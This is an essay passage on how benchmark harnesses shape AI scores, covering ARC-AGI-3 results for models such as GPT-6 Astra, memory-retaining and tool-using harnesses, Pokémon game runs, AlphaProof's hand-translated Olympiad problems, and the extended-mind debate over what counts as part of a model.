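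The second harness followed a complaint from OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the official harness at the time discarded the reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, and discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text.

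ARC Prize had earlier blamed the models' reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and found three recurring kinds of mistake behind their scores of less than 1%. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that loses its plans after every move will probably make many reasoning errors. The record of its play will not show which of them it would have made anyway.

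### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the *semi-private* games, which the public cannot see. It ran the model at six settings that control how much it reasons before replying. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
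|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra's worst score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points above its best with the Standard harness. The reasoning setting made a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the Provider Adapter, although scores with the adapter were so close to 100% that they had little room to improve. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so gaps of a point or two, such as the one between "high" and "max", may be chance.

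Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize does not explain why. A model without private reasoning may do any thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that thinking may move into the private part, which is lost after every move. If so, the lost memory can hurt the model's play more than a small amount of reasoning improves it.

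Astra's score of 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness. Constantin (2026) credits only the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory functions in July and reached only 38.3%. Sol's score was on the public games, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but a difference between the sets of games is unlikely to account for 60 points.

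Both harnesses send the grids in the same form, so Astra must have been able to read them well enough to play almost perfectly. Perception may still explain part of the gap. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each move when it kept its reasoning, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Recognizing that a block of red cells is a door is partly perception, and a model that loses its reasoning may have to do it again on the next move.

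### Forgetting as a handicap and as a test

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it supplies all the information a model needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Deciding what will matter later is an intellectual skill, and Astra was good at it. It invented a compact notation for each game, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", for example, to record a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

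But a person who presses a key still remembers why she pressed it. To put people in the model's position, an experimenter would have to run a relay in which a new player took over after every move and knew only the grids, the past moves and the notes earlier players had left. Such a team might play badly, but we would not conclude that its members couldn't understand the game.

The Standard harness also removes the private reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to keep and rely on throughout a conversation. A defender of ARC Prize could answer that an intelligent system should cope with unfamiliar conditions, since adapting to what is new is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. That's a fair reply, but it makes the score harder to interpret, because a model can get 62.7% either by being slow to understand the games or by being bad at writing notes to itself. Astra understood nearly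 all the games under the other harness, which let it keep its earlier reasoning, so its lower score under the Standard harness came almost entirely from losing that reasoning.

The Provider Adapter score is therefore better for comparing a model with people, at least on this point. In that harness, at the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. Those conditions may still be harder for some models than for others, because a model trained to work from visible notes will have its score lowered less.

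Later scores suggest that other models have a similar gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report on results that ARC Prize announced in December, says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with a provider adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, so the adapter narrowed the difference between the two models from about 20 points to 2.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%, which shows that a model can do well from its own notes, though the other two did better when they kept their reasoning.

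### Harnesses that do more than remember

Other developers have built harnesses that also give a model tools, methods or advice. ARC Prize's main objection to these harnesses, which follows Chollet's point about skill that developers supply, is that they can contain the cleverness of the people who wrote them.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper supports this with an early test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and that neither reading the grids nor the format of the replies was limiting the models' performance.

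The second conclusion does not quite follow from TR87. The Duke harness let the model run programs on its past observations, and a program can find shapes in a grid of numbers that the model might miss when reading the grid as text. Astra's later success without such tools is better evidence that a model can read the grids. Two games also provide little evidence for the first conclusion, and other results have since weakened it.

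Symbolica, an AI company, reported a score of about 36% on the public games within a day of their release. In its harness, one copy of a model directs other copies to explore the game without playing it itself. The other copies send back short written summaries, which keep the director's record small enough to use. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had reported a much higher score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness called Schema. Schema has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the rules of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and use the program to plan.

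With these reports, we can compare one model in three harnesses on the same 25 public games:

| Harness | What it does for the model | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | Returns its visible notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's version | Also keeps its reasoning and compacts long records | 38.3% |
| Schema | Has it build and test a program of the game | 95.35% |

Nobody outside the team has verified the Schema score, and the team's method tends to raise it. The team first ran the model at the second-highest reasoning setting, then used the highest setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result for each. Keeping the better of two results raises the average if scores vary by chance. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the 57-point gap between Schema and OpenAI's version.

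Schema's instructions don't describe the objects in any particular game, whereas programmers gave the early analogy programs finished descriptions. The instructions do direct the model to look for objects and rules, and to test its ideas before acting on them. A person learns such habits at school, and many people would call them part of intelligence. When a model gets them from instructions, part of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

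### When everything changes at once

Strands Agents, a company with a harness to promote, reports a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. It compares this with the 30.16% that the model received from ARC Prize, but the two scores appear to come from different sets of games. Strands mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, while ARC Prize's figure comes from the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's paper says the public games are easier, but its *Official Testing Policy* says the opposite.

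Even if both scores came from the same games, they would not show whether the file, the programs or the longer plans that the Strands harness provides for caused most of the difference. The harness writes every grid and move to a file, and it lets the model search that file, write and run programs, and plan many moves at a time. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Judging by the published code, the harness also starts a fresh copy of the model whenever it needs more moves, so most of the model's information about the game comes from the files. If so, a model can play almost perfectly without keeping its private reasoning, as long as it can look up what happened.

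That question may not have a single answer. Suppose a model scores 30% with neither a full record nor the ability to run programs. It still scores 30% with only the record, which is too long to read, or with only the programs, which have nothing to search. With both, it scores 95%. Each feature adds 65 points if the other is present and nothing if it isn't, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them, as with the describing and reasoning models in the picture puzzles.

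An experimenter can discover this only by testing every combination. Two features require four tests, and five require 32. Each of Astra's runs in ARC Prize's tests cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, which helps explain why developers usually report only the complete harness. OpenAI likewise left out combinations in its experiment, though it changed only two settings. It published scores with both off and both on, but not with either one on alone.

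Improvements at the output end can also raise a score. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with new ones, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The model and its allowance of calls stayed the same. The new controls let the model adjust the speed of movement and send several commands in a single reply, so here too at least two things changed together. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a difference in success this large about 3% of the time.

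### Pokémon with and without a map

AI developers were comparing models through long games before ARC-AGI-3. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related Pokémon Blue. The two models had different tools and received different information, so Joel Zhang, the independent engineer who ran Gemini's game, warned against comparing the results, though many viewers saw a victory for Gemini.

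Zhang's harness gave Gemini a map of the places it had visited and text taken directly from the game's memory, such as its position and which squares it could walk on. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 explains that the model had trouble using the screen's pixels, so the harness translated the screen's contents into text. When Zhang removed the pictures altogether during one part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before, which suggests that it got most of its information about the game from the harness's text.

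The report also gives the times of two complete runs. The first took about 813 hours, and the second, after Zhang had improved the harness, took about 406. One run of each kind is too few to rule out luck, but the improvement again came without a better model.

By 2026, a model could finish a long game without such help. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a later remake of the first game, with a harness that supplied only images of the screen. Anthropic reported the same of Claude Fable 5. These runs do not measure how much the map and the text helped Gemini, because the model, the game and the rest of the harness also changed. A better test would give one current model the same game with and without the text.

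GPT-5.6 Sol could finish Pokémon, a long commercial game, from raw images in the same year that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, which did not require it to interpret images. Its training data probably included a great deal about Pokémon, whereas it had no prior information about the ARC-AGI-3 games. Finishing a game from raw images therefore does not guarantee the kind of learning that ARC Prize wants to measure.

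Some newer harnesses leave more of the preparation to the model. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that starts without prior memories or tools made for the game. As it plays, the model stores what it learns, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions. It reached early and middle stages of Pokémon Red and Emerald. A model that builds its own map deserves more credit than one that receives an identical map from an engineer.

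### Translating the Olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three by searching for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

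The contestants read the problems in ordinary mathematical prose, but AlphaProof received them in Lean, after people had translated them by hand. This removed the work of understanding the prose, much as a list of objects removes the work of finding shapes in an ARC puzzle. The translation did not include the solutions, so where a problem asked for an unknown value, AlphaProof had to propose the answer before proving it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the results, thought that the translation was a qualification worth mentioning but that the program had done the essential mathematics. He considered the time the program took more important, since some problems took up to three days and contestants have nine hours in all.

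DeepMind had a program that could translate problems into Lean, and used it to produce training problems. Translation mistakes matter much less in training, because a system can still learn from a mistranslated problem. In the contest, one misplaced condition could make a hard problem easy or impossible. Using the program there would also have meant measuring translation and proof together.

A year later, a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think both read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It scored 35 points, enough for gold, and OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. These results showed that an AI system could do the whole task without a human translator. They are little evidence of how AlphaProof would have done without one, because the newer systems used different methods on different problems.

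Formal language also had advantages. Lean accepts only valid steps, so AlphaProof could discard every faulty proof before anyone saw it, whereas Deep Think had no such external check on its final answers. Each system had help at a different point, so the difference between the 2024 and 2025 results can't be explained simply by the removal of a handicap.

### What gets the credit

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, who proposed the ten faculties, argued in 2026 for testing whole systems, including any tools that come with the model. People who use AI use the whole system, and their results depend on all of it. A score for the model alone also has no clear meaning in a long task, because a model with no record of its earlier moves can hardly do the task. Even in what ARC Prize calls a test without a harness, software gives the model its own earlier replies.

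If a system has a calculator, an arithmetic test no longer shows whether the model itself can do arithmetic. This objection to testing models with tools is stronger the more a tool resembles the ability under test. A calculator barely affects a test of budget planning, but it invalidates a test of long division. Similarly, a maze-solving program is a fair tool for a system that has to deliver parcels, but not if the test is meant to measure planning.

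The boundary between a model and its tools also changes over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers first added it from outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. The same improvement may then count as outside help one year and as part of the model the next, even if it works the same way.

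Philosophers have argued about such cases since Andy Clark and David Chalmers published *The Extended Mind* in 1998. The paper describes Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and that part of his mind is in the notebook.

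Clark and Chalmers did not count every book a person might consult as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can easily find things in it, and trusts it without a second thought. They tentatively added a further condition, that Otto accepted the information at some earlier time and that it is in the notebook for that reason. Astra's notes in the Standard harness seem to meet all these conditions, since they are present at every move and Astra wrote them. Strategies from an engineer would fail the last condition. On this view, the notes belong to the player and the engineer's advice does not, which matches what ARC Prize thinks it should measure.

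Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room gets warmer. The strip and the air constantly affect each other, but only the strip bends. Otto similarly depends on his notebook, but the thinking may still happen only in his head. They also argued that marks on paper have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts do not need a reader to have meaning.

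A defender of Clark and Chalmers can accept the point about the thermostat, because they argued that the notebook plays the same part in Otto's life as memory plays in Inga's, not just that he is connected to it. Adams and Aizawa disagree because human memory has many features that a notebook lacks. For instance, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. How much these differences matter depends on how broadly we define memory. A definition that required the peculiarities of human memory would exclude most AI systems, whatever their harness did.

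A tester often doesn't need to settle whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind. If she wants to know whether he can find his way around New York, she should let him keep it, because he will have it with him on the street. She should take it away if she wants to know how badly the disease has damaged his memory. She would learn most by testing him both ways, as ARC Prize now does with AI models.
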